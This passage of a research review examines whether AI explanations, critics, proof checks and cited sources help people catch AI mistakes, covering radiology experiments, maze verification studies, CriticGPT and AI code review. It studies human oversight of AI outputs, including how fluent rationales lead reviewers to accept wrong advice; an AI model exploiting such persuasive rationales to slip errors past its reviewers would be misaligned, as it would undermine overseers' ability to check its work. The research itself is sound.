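The 2026 version uses "productive override" to mean an evaluator's rejection of a recommendation that the experts also thought wrong. It finds that rationales suppress such overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Wright and Okoone report the direction of this effect but give no rates.

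In the 2024 version, Lane and colleagues had found nearly the opposite among evaluators who clicked more. When GPT-4 failed an entry on objective criteria, these evaluators were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. Lane and colleagues took this as early evidence of scrutiny. Both findings could be true if only a minority of evaluators checked the rationales. But evaluators chose how much to click, and Lane and colleagues acknowledged in that version that people who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have been looking for material to justify their decision.

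### Overriding wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) directly measured overrides in an experiment where people received AI advice based on several kinds of data, with or without plain-language explanations. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. This difference could be due to chance. Explanations could have done anything from cutting the odds of an override by about 30% to raising them by 20%.

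Explanations in that experiment did increase the share of correct decisions, by 2 to 4 percentage points depending on how the advice was presented. According to the paper, this does not necessarily mean that people became better at telling right advice from wrong, since they may just have followed the AI more often.

Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues reported a larger fall in overrides, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a probability that its answer was correct. The researchers called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In an August 2026 revision, they dropped the phrase and reported that the differences among the four conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The comparison also doesn't show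 how much harm the explanation did, since the probability may have helped by giving people a reason to recheck an answer marked, for example, "55% likely to be right".

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, show in the most detail how reliance can rise without any change in accuracy. They had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

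Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

A small calculation shows why this hardly affects accuracy. If explanations raise reliance by x points on right predictions and y points on wrong ones, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy changes by

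0.7x − 0.3y.

If reliance on right predictions and reliance on wrong ones both rise by 5 points, accuracy improves by 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If reliance on wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as reliance on right ones, the gain disappears.

These results fit with earlier research on other kinds of explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that feature attributions and similar explanations often do not improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone. Fernandes and colleagues take a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that people with AI tend to do better than people alone, but that one shouldn't expect the pair to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

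In the logic experiment, the average participant outperformed the AI, even in the full-trace group. But the researchers had chosen problems that the AI often got wrong, which left people plenty of room to improve on it. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right more often, 30% of the people who saw only its prediction outperformed it. About 23% of those given persuasive explanations did, although the difference could be due to chance.

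### Why reasons raise agreement

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these effects. One is *fluency*, where people take smoothly written text as a sign that the AI is right or that they have understood the problem. Another is that people use the reasons as a *shortcut*, agreeing because the AI has given reasons without judging how good they are. A third is *reading load*, where the text takes time and attention that people would otherwise have spent on the problem.

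Plainer wording should help if the cause is fluency, and shorter text should help if the cause is reading load, but neither would do much if reviewers are taking a shortcut. The experiments differ in which of these causes they can test.

| Experiment | Fluency | Shortcut | Reading load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | No, only ratings of enjoyment | No | Poorly, since the model and the button also changed |
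| Chen, Gao and Liang | No | In part, since people decided alone first | Yes, for short texts |
| Lane and colleagues | Only by comparing rationales that differed in other ways | In part | No |
| Marusich and colleagues | In part, by varying persuasive style | No | No, since texts had similar lengths |

Marusich and colleagues expected reliance to increase with persuasiveness, but it didn't. The neutral explanations had at least as much effect as the persuasive ones, and the effect seemed to shrink when the style was extreme. People may have found the exaggerated language off-putting. So persuasive wording is probably not what makes people agree. Fluency could still be a cause, because even the neutral explanations were smooth and grammatical. To test this properly, researchers would need a group that reads the same reasons in clumsy prose.

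Lane and colleagues found in 2025 that evaluators agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. This is hard to interpret because a rationale may be more persuasive when an entry has obvious faults, and the study did not randomly assign strong or weak rationales to the same entry.

The hiring experiment is better evidence on the amount of text. Three paragraphs had nearly the same effect on agreement as one, which is evidence against both the reading-load explanation and the idea that more arguments persuade more, but fits the shortcut explanation well. The words appeared on screen at 20 per second, several times faster than most people read, so some participants may have noticed little more than that the AI had given reasons.

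Fernandes and colleagues provide limited evidence about the load of reading long traces. Participants in all three groups reported about the same workload, and those who saw summaries took longer on average than those who saw full traces (59 minutes versus 51). Both groups also answered extra questions about the reasoning, which makes their times hard to compare with the answer-only group's 43 minutes. Participants may have skimmed the full traces, in which case they would have felt no extra load and gained nothing from the text.

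Eye tracking shows more directly how people use explanations. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded where participants looked as they reviewed an AI's advice on a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. The paper concludes that explanations replaced independent checking. However, explanations didn't lead participants to accept more of the advice, and three participants never noticed them. People may therefore often read an explanation instead of checking the plan, even when this doesn't change their decision.

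Reading an explanation may do a reviewer less harm if they can quickly check its claims. Explanations have had a positive result with radiologists, who have the scan in front of them. Fernandes and colleagues propose testing whether ease of checking matters by giving people logic problems where they can sometimes see the right answer with one click and sometimes can't.

They also recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. A weak form of this was not enough in the hiring experiment, where everyone recorded a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and the AI's reasoning still increased agreement. But choosing "hire" takes much less thought than writing down why, and participants who had written that a candidate was an excellent fit might have found that judgment harder to forget.

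## Radiologists reviewing AI diagnoses

In one experiment, radiologists who read an AI's step-by-step reasons diagnosed more patients correctly than those who saw only its diagnosis. People solving logic problems or screening job candidates gained little from an AI's reasons and sometimes did worse with them. Unlike those participants, radiologists have years of training in the task and a scan on which to look for whatever the AI describes.

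### Twenty cases and four kinds of help

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases, which makes 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. They had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

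- **No AI** (24 radiologists).
- **Bare diagnosis** (24). GPT-4 gave its best guess, with at most a brief reason that mostly repeated the case description.
- **Differential diagnosis** (30). GPT-4 listed the five likeliest diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each.
- **Chain of thought** (23). GPT-4 gave a diagnosis and explained it step by step.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The version they used dates from early 2024, so newer models have long overtaken it.

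| Group | Gain in accuracy over no AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain of thought | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the last gain as "12.2%", but its results section reports it in percentage points, as does *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a statement from LMU University Hospital, one of the institutions involved.

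Much of that gain could come from having an AI diagnosis at all. A better measure of the explanation's effect is its advantage over the diagnosis alone, which was 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the paper puts this advantage at 7.0 points, no longer significant (P = 0.081). However, it gives the same figures for the chain of thought compared with no AI, alongside a gain of 15.1 points, so one of the two may be an error. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the advantage over the diagnosis alone to 2.5 points.

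### Reasons for diagnosing an eye tumour

The paper reproduces GPT-4's advice on a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for years. According to the case description, an MRI had shown a mass in the eye socket, and other scans had shown masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormally dense bone in the spine. Surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

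The chain-of-thought explanation correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. A radiologist could check its main steps against different things:

| Step in the explanation | What a radiologist could check it against |
|---|---|
| The MRI shows a mass in the right eye socket | The image and the case description |
| The cancer has spread to the liver, lymph nodes and spine | The case description, and any image of those areas |
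| Years of blindness suggest an old disease of the eye, such as melanoma | Her medical knowledge |
| "Pathological Confirmation": surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue | The case description, which gives no result for the tissue |

A careful reader could catch the mistake in the last step. Removing an eye to examine it doesn't confirm anything until someone reports what the tissue showed.

Every imaging finding in the explanation also appears in the case description. A radiologist who finds the mass on the MRI can confirm that it is real, but not that GPT-4 detected it in the image. Pae Sun Suh and colleagues found that language models did about equally well on Image Challenge cases with and without the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases*. GPT-4 may therefore have relied mostly on the text. If so, the radiologist's own reading of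 the scan is an even more useful check, because it adds evidence that the AI didn't use.

This chain of thought is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a reasoning trace. It states the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists the reasons, so GPT-4 can't have used those written reasons to reach the diagnosis. A radiologist can still check whether they support it, just as a reader can check the factors of 391.

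The differential diagnosis for the same patient put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma among its five options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses not on it.

### When GPT-4 was wrong

The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Its figures support this when explanations are compared with a differential diagnosis, but not when they are compared with a diagnosis alone. In the table below, "rejected" means that a radiologist gave a different diagnosis from GPT-4's, though the radiologist's diagnosis could also be wrong.

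| | Bare diagnosis | Chain of thought | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | 15 | 16 | 13 (first on the list) |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 72% | 70% | 20–37% |
| Right diagnoses rejected | 11% | 8% | 12–25% |

The paper reports these rates separately for correct and incorrect explanations. For two of the groups, the counts can be calculated from the published percentages and group sizes. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 34 of 120 assessments when shown only the diagnosis, and in 28 of 92 when also shown the chain of thought. The explanation does not appear to have made them better at rejecting wrong advice, but with only four or five cases with a wrong diagnosis per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

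Radiologists gave GPT-4's correct diagnosis in 340 of 460 assessments with the chain of thought (73.9%) and in 320 of 480 with the bare diagnosis (66.7%). This 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire advantage of the chain of thought. About 4.6 points arose because GPT-4 was right on one more case when the prompt asked for steps, and the other 2.6 because radiologists accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often.

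This is a real benefit, since an explanation should help people accept more right advice without accepting noticeably more wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues found further support in a separate analysis. When they controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the bare diagnosis.

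They also compared the groups on only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or incorrect in every format. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% of the time for those who saw only the diagnosis and 95.8% for those who saw the differential. The explanations had no significant effect. The percentages are consistent with there being eight such cases, and the high scores suggest that GPT-4 was probably right on all of them, so the comparison could hardly test whether explanations help people catch errors.

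Errors in the explanations seemed to have little effect on whether radiologists followed correct diagnoses. In the chain-of-thought group, the researchers classed the explanations for 8 of the 16 correct diagnoses as incorrect. Radiologists followed these diagnoses 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% for those with correct explanations. They were right to accept the diagnoses, but the result is little evidence that they checked each step of the reasoning.

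GPT-4 alone also outperformed the radiologists in every group. Copying every chain-of-thought diagnosis would have scored 80%. The radiologists' review made the results slightly worse overall, because they rejected some right diagnoses and seldom corrected wrong ones.

### A persuasive case for the wrong tumour

In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Taehee Lee, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital examined what happens when an AI gives a good argument for a wrong diagnosis. Ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients, first unaided and then with one of two AI systems, assigned at random. Both times, they chose from a list of diagnoses, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*.

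GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. Each suggestion came with a written rationale.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a better rationale multiplied the odds of rejecting a right suggestion by 0.79 and the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. Greater expertise multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54. For a reader who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions, a better rationale would raise the share to 63%, and greater expertise would lower it to 35%. If the two effects multiply, an expert with a good rationale would accept wrong suggestions about as often as a less expert reader with a poor one.

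A 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The AI wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that crossed from the pleura into the space between the ribs and showed up strongly but unevenly with contrast dye. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

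If the nodule looked as described, the readers could have confirmed every finding on the scan and still missed the error. To catch it, they would also have had to ask whether those findings fitted a fibrous tumour just as well. Answering that question requires knowledge of both diseases, which may be why expertise protected readers.

The AI's good arguments helped readers diagnose another patient, a man with diabetes and a cough. Three of the five readers had chosen a wrong diagnosis on their own. The AI correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and pointed to a ring-shaped sign and fast-growing cavities on the CT scan. All five then gave the right diagnosis.

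As in the contest study, the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad rationales to the same suggestion. Part of the effect may therefore come from the diagnoses themselves, because a wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for and to believe. Every suggestion came with a rationale, so the study can't show whether readers would have done better with the diagnosis alone.

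### Boxes, example images and highlighted regions

Older systems for medical images usually explained a diagnosis with pictures. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI tool. Radiologists had prepared the advice and explanations, and the physicians were told that the tool performed about as well as experts. The advice was correct in six of the eight cases.

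One group of physicians saw *local* explanations, which were boxes drawn around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw *global* explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease.

| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
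| Average time spent on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The boxes helped more than the example images when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the final diagnoses in both groups were wrong, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. One X-ray showed a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Of the physicians who received correct advice, 93% diagnosed it, compared with 19% of those who received the wrong advice that the patient had pneumonia.

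Physicians also accepted the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show how many of the errors the explanations caused. Some errors may have occurred because the X-rays were hard to read.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include such a group. The researchers asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, using nine case descriptions. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see them without. Some predictions came from models the researchers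 had deliberately biased.

The clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline with a normal model and its explanations. It fell 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed that a biased model was responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore accurately reveal a model's fault and still not help the people reading it. A highlighted area of bone shows which part of the image influenced the model, but a clinician still has to work out that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia and that the model may be using it as a sign of age.

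Even specialists may gain little from saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. Saliency maps have also failed basic tests of whether they reflect what a model has learned, so they may have given the neurosurgeons little useful information.

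### Why radiologists did better in one experiment

Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the physicians in the 2022 study, but the AI's accuracy can't explain the difference. The imaginary tool in the 2022 study was right in 75% of cases, as was GPT-4 when it gave only a diagnosis. Accuracy does affect how much people rely on an AI, though. In an earlier Seoul study with 30 readers, people accepted more of an AI's suggestions when it was highly accurate (Imaging Technology News, 2023).

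Access to the scan helps a reviewer catch an AI error only if she can interpret the scan well enough to disagree. The physicians in the 2022 study could open each X-ray in a full medical viewer before and after they saw the advice, but most still gave a wrong diagnosis when the tool was wrong.

Expertise is therefore a more likely explanation for the gap in accuracy between the two experiments. Three quarters of the 2022 participants were residents, doctors still training in their specialty, while Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists were fully licensed and mostly had long experience. The radiologists in the 2022 experiment also distinguished more sharply between right and wrong advice than the other physicians did when rating its usefulness. The Seoul results support this explanation too. But the two experiments used different cases and different kinds of AI errors, so expertise probably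 doesn't explain the whole gap.

Radiologists with more expertise don't necessarily benefit more from AI. Severin Schramm and colleagues found that assistance from a language model helped less experienced readers of brain MRI most and expert neuroradiologists only marginally (AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*). Although experts can reject more of the bad advice, they also need less of the good advice. The specialists in Spitzer and colleagues' study are something of an exception. On cases from their own fields, they gained 13.0 points when shown the chain of thought, compared with having no AI, which was about as much as the whole group gained.

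The kind of explanation shown probably matters less than the headline result suggests. The written steps name findings and connect them to a diagnosis, which a box cannot do. The differential diagnosis also gave written reasons, at about the same length (209 words on average, against 189), but radiologists who saw it followed wrong advice most often. Those who saw only a bare diagnosis rejected wrong advice as often as those who read the steps. Most likely, experienced radiologists caught GPT-4's errors from the case and the scan, and the steps mainly gave them reasons to accept correct diagnoses.

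If so, reviewers depend on having evidence that the AI's advice did not shape, and some ways of improving the AI could weaken that evidence. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o in Seoul partly because radiologists had described the images for it. Schramm and colleagues likewise found that a language model was more accurate when more experienced readers described the scans. But models are easily misled by wording. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports that misleading prompts did the most damage on questions that included images, which suggests that the text may override what the image shows. A radiologist who mistakes a fibrous tumour for a sarcoma, and describes it that way, could get back a fluent argument for sarcoma. The argument would agree with her because it was based on her description, so she would have to return to the scan to find the mistake.

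## Critics, cited sources and proof checkers as aids to checking

A radiologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis has to reinterpret the scan herself, but some reviewers can get help with checking. A second AI can point a programmer to a suspect line of code, a citation can lead a reader to the sentence behind a claim, and a proof checker can test every step of a mathematical argument. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

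### Solving a maze and checking a path

Suppose an AI reports that a large maze has a way out. A person given only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

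Easy checking can make even a bad AI useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, a person working alone is right with probability h, and she can always tell whether the AI's answer is right. She accepts the right answers and solves the remaining problems herself, so her accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h.

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. An AI that is right 80% of the time would raise it to 96%. The calculation assumes that the person is just as accurate on the problems the AI gets wrong as on the rest, which is optimistic if both find the same problems hard.

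Fok and Weld reviewed earlier studies of 29 decision tasks and judged that in 24 of them the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer. Most of these explanations were feature attributions. In 21 of the 24 tasks, people with the AI's help did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation did allow verification, people with the AI's help outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

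If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, as with the factors of 391. They don't extend the argument to debugging a system or predicting its behavior on other cases.

A check may also settle less than the reviewer needs. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one doesn't show that the others are farther away, so the AI would have to draw the shortest path to each. The readers in Seoul who accepted a wrong diagnosis of sarcoma also lacked this kind of comparison.

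### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test whether people check an AI's answers more when checking takes less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it.

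Online participants saw mazes with four marked exits and had to find the one reachable from the starting point. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on overreliance |
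|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, with no clear effect in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Higher with written directions, which did no better than the bare suggestion |
| Path that stops at the wall, or turns blue after crossing it | 31 new participants | Zero when the path turned blue |
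| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

In a fifth experiment, 76 participants valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to understand.

The results support the idea that people check when it saves them enough work. Checking a path takes about as much effort as solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one. Written directions contain the same information as a highlighted path, but the reader has to trace them through the maze step by step. This could also explain why reasoning traces didn't help people with the logic problems, since working through a long trace may take as much effort as solving the problem.

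The lack of an effect in medium mazes suggests that the saving has to be large, although the data don't rule out a modest benefit there. The zero for blue paths comes from only 15 people. The experiments also favoured explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Outside a maze, an AI that lacks an important fact, as the one in the hiring experiment did, can support a wrong recommendation with reasons that are all true, and making those reasons easier to check would not expose the problem.

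### Training an AI to find bugs

Code is hard to review because a reviewer has to search all of it for mistakes. An AI *critic* can replace part of this search by making a specific complaint for the reviewer to check. For example, a programmer asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code tested whether a file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI built in 2024, pointed out that someone could get around this test by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer can confirm this in a minute by trying the path "/safedir2/secret", which passes the test though the file is in a different folder.

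McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained CriticGPT, starting from a model of the GPT-4 family:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. Critics wrote several critiques of the code, and the contractors ranked them.
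3. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. Without a known bug, a contractor may struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether a confident critique has missed something serious. When the researchers left out the inserted bugs, the critics were much worse.

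A critic that makes more complaints catches more bugs, but it also invents more. To control this, the researchers had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + k × number of passages criticised.

A larger k favours longer critiques, which increases both the real bugs caught and the false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would help reviewers most.

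CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than reviewers who worked alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because deleting a false comment requires checking one claim, while adding a new one requires searching the code.

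The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures suggest that a critic can direct people to answers worth a second look. They aren't a fair comparison of reviewers with and without help, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

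### Developers who start from an AI's review

Reviewers who find more bugs with a critic's help may still search poorly for the bugs it missed. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing deliberately inserted problems such as duplicated code and faulty logic. The developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that covered every inserted problem and was presented as AI-generated.

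With no AI review, developers found a median of 50% of the inserted problems. With ChatGPT's review, they also found a median of 50%, even though it had already given them 42% on average. If they had searched for the remaining problems as successfully as unaided developers, they would have found roughly

42% + (58% × 0.5) = 71%.

This estimate is generous, because ChatGPT may have found the easier problems and left the harder ones. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines it had flagged, while unaided developers commented on more varied parts of the code. ChatGPT's review led developers to report more minor issues, but it did not save them time or raise their confidence.

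When given the complete review, developers usually reported all the inserted problems, so they were willing to accept good help. They saved no time, though, because they had to understand and check each comment. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted her own comments, so that she searches the whole program before seeing which parts the AI commented on.

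Two years later, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, still describes these findings when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) notes a lack of research on making such reviews more transparent. Current models find many more bugs than the version of GPT-4 used in Tufano's experiment, so repeating the experiment might well show a benefit. The new experiment would also have to test whether developers still look for what the AI has missed.

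Recent workplace evidence mostly concerns how developers respond to AI comments on their code. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers closed or declined to act on 26.2% of a tool's comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a study in which 60–70% of comments from language models remained unresolved. Developers may ignore a correct comment that seems trivial, so these figures are not false-alarm rates. They also don't measure how many bugs the AI missed.

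*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems soon produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. She also warned that developers might rely on it too much. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* similarly worried that reviewers would assume that if there were another problem, "the bot would have written it."

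An AI critic's ability to find bugs also depends on what it knows about the code's purpose. In a small test, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. For bugs that depended on unstated knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one set of five runs, the AI objected to a sorting assumption in a function for interpolating rates, missed that the interpolation method was wrong, and declared the code correct. More careful reading would not necessarily have helped, since the code did not state which method the users needed.

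### Right answers with faulty reasons

A reviewer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Suppose the mistake is in step 5, but she objects to step 2, which is correct. An experiment that records only her verdict would count this as a success, although she might accept the same mistake in the next solution. To measure whether a critic helps people find real errors, researchers need long solutions in which experts have marked the mistakes.

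Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled such solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. They say few collections of this kind exist because marking errors in long reasoning takes expensive expert time. In the 2025 version of the paper, they describe an earlier experiment on simpler material, summaries of texts, in which people found about 50% more flaws with AI critiques than without them.

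One part of the collection contains arguments about whether a computer program is correct. Recchia and colleagues tested how often AI models and human experts could identify what was wrong with a faulty argument.

| | Best AI model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments with a wrong verdict on the program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% |

A reader who knows the verdict is wrong can infer that the argument contains a mistake, but she has no such clue when the verdict is right. Some of the drop may also come from ambiguity, since experts often disagreed about what was wrong with flawed arguments that had right verdicts. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2025 or earlier, but the difference between the two rows may last longer.

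Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined this difference more closely in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using mistakes that models had made unprompted. Three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Of the solutions, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. Eight AI checkers then looked for errors, with and without access to the correct answer.

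When the checkers were given the correct answer, they flagged about 30 percentage points more of the solutions that had reached a wrong answer. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the average detection rate fell from about 52% to 44%. This fall could be chance because there were so few solutions, but there is no sign that the correct answer helped. The checkers' prompt included a warning that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

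A checker can detect a wrong answer by comparing it with the correct one, without following the physics. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a program that only compared answers would average 89% across flawed and sound solutions, compared with 80% for the AI checkers. But it would miss all 24 flawed solutions whose answers were right.

The researchers then gave seven of the checkers false answers presented as correct. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer. Of 177 cases in which a checker had found the exact faulty step without seeing any answer, the checkers passed 98 as error-free when given the matching false answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the checkers flagged sound solutions much more often and usually blamed a correct step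 in the middle.

This could easily happen outside the experiment, because answer keys contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and judged that 16 had a wrong or physically defective official answer. People may be vulnerable in the same way, since participants in the study of planted errors also flagged fewer flaws when they saw the right verdict. One precaution is to have a critic examine the reasoning before it sees any answer key.

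Most of the false steps in the 24 solutions were in side remarks, in attempts the model later repaired, or in calculations that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was for a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the resonance frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its reason was that the amplitude fell. This error doesn't matter to a student who only needs the answer, but it could mislead one who applies the same reasoning to another instrument.

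### Sources a reader can open

A reader can check many factual answers against one sentence from a reliable source, without following an argument. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace. Highlighting helps much less when an AI classifies a film review as positive, because the reviewer may praise the film in the highlighted passage and then call it terrible.

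Experiments suggest that sources help people more than explanations do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested an AI assistant for checking whether AI outputs were factually correct. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

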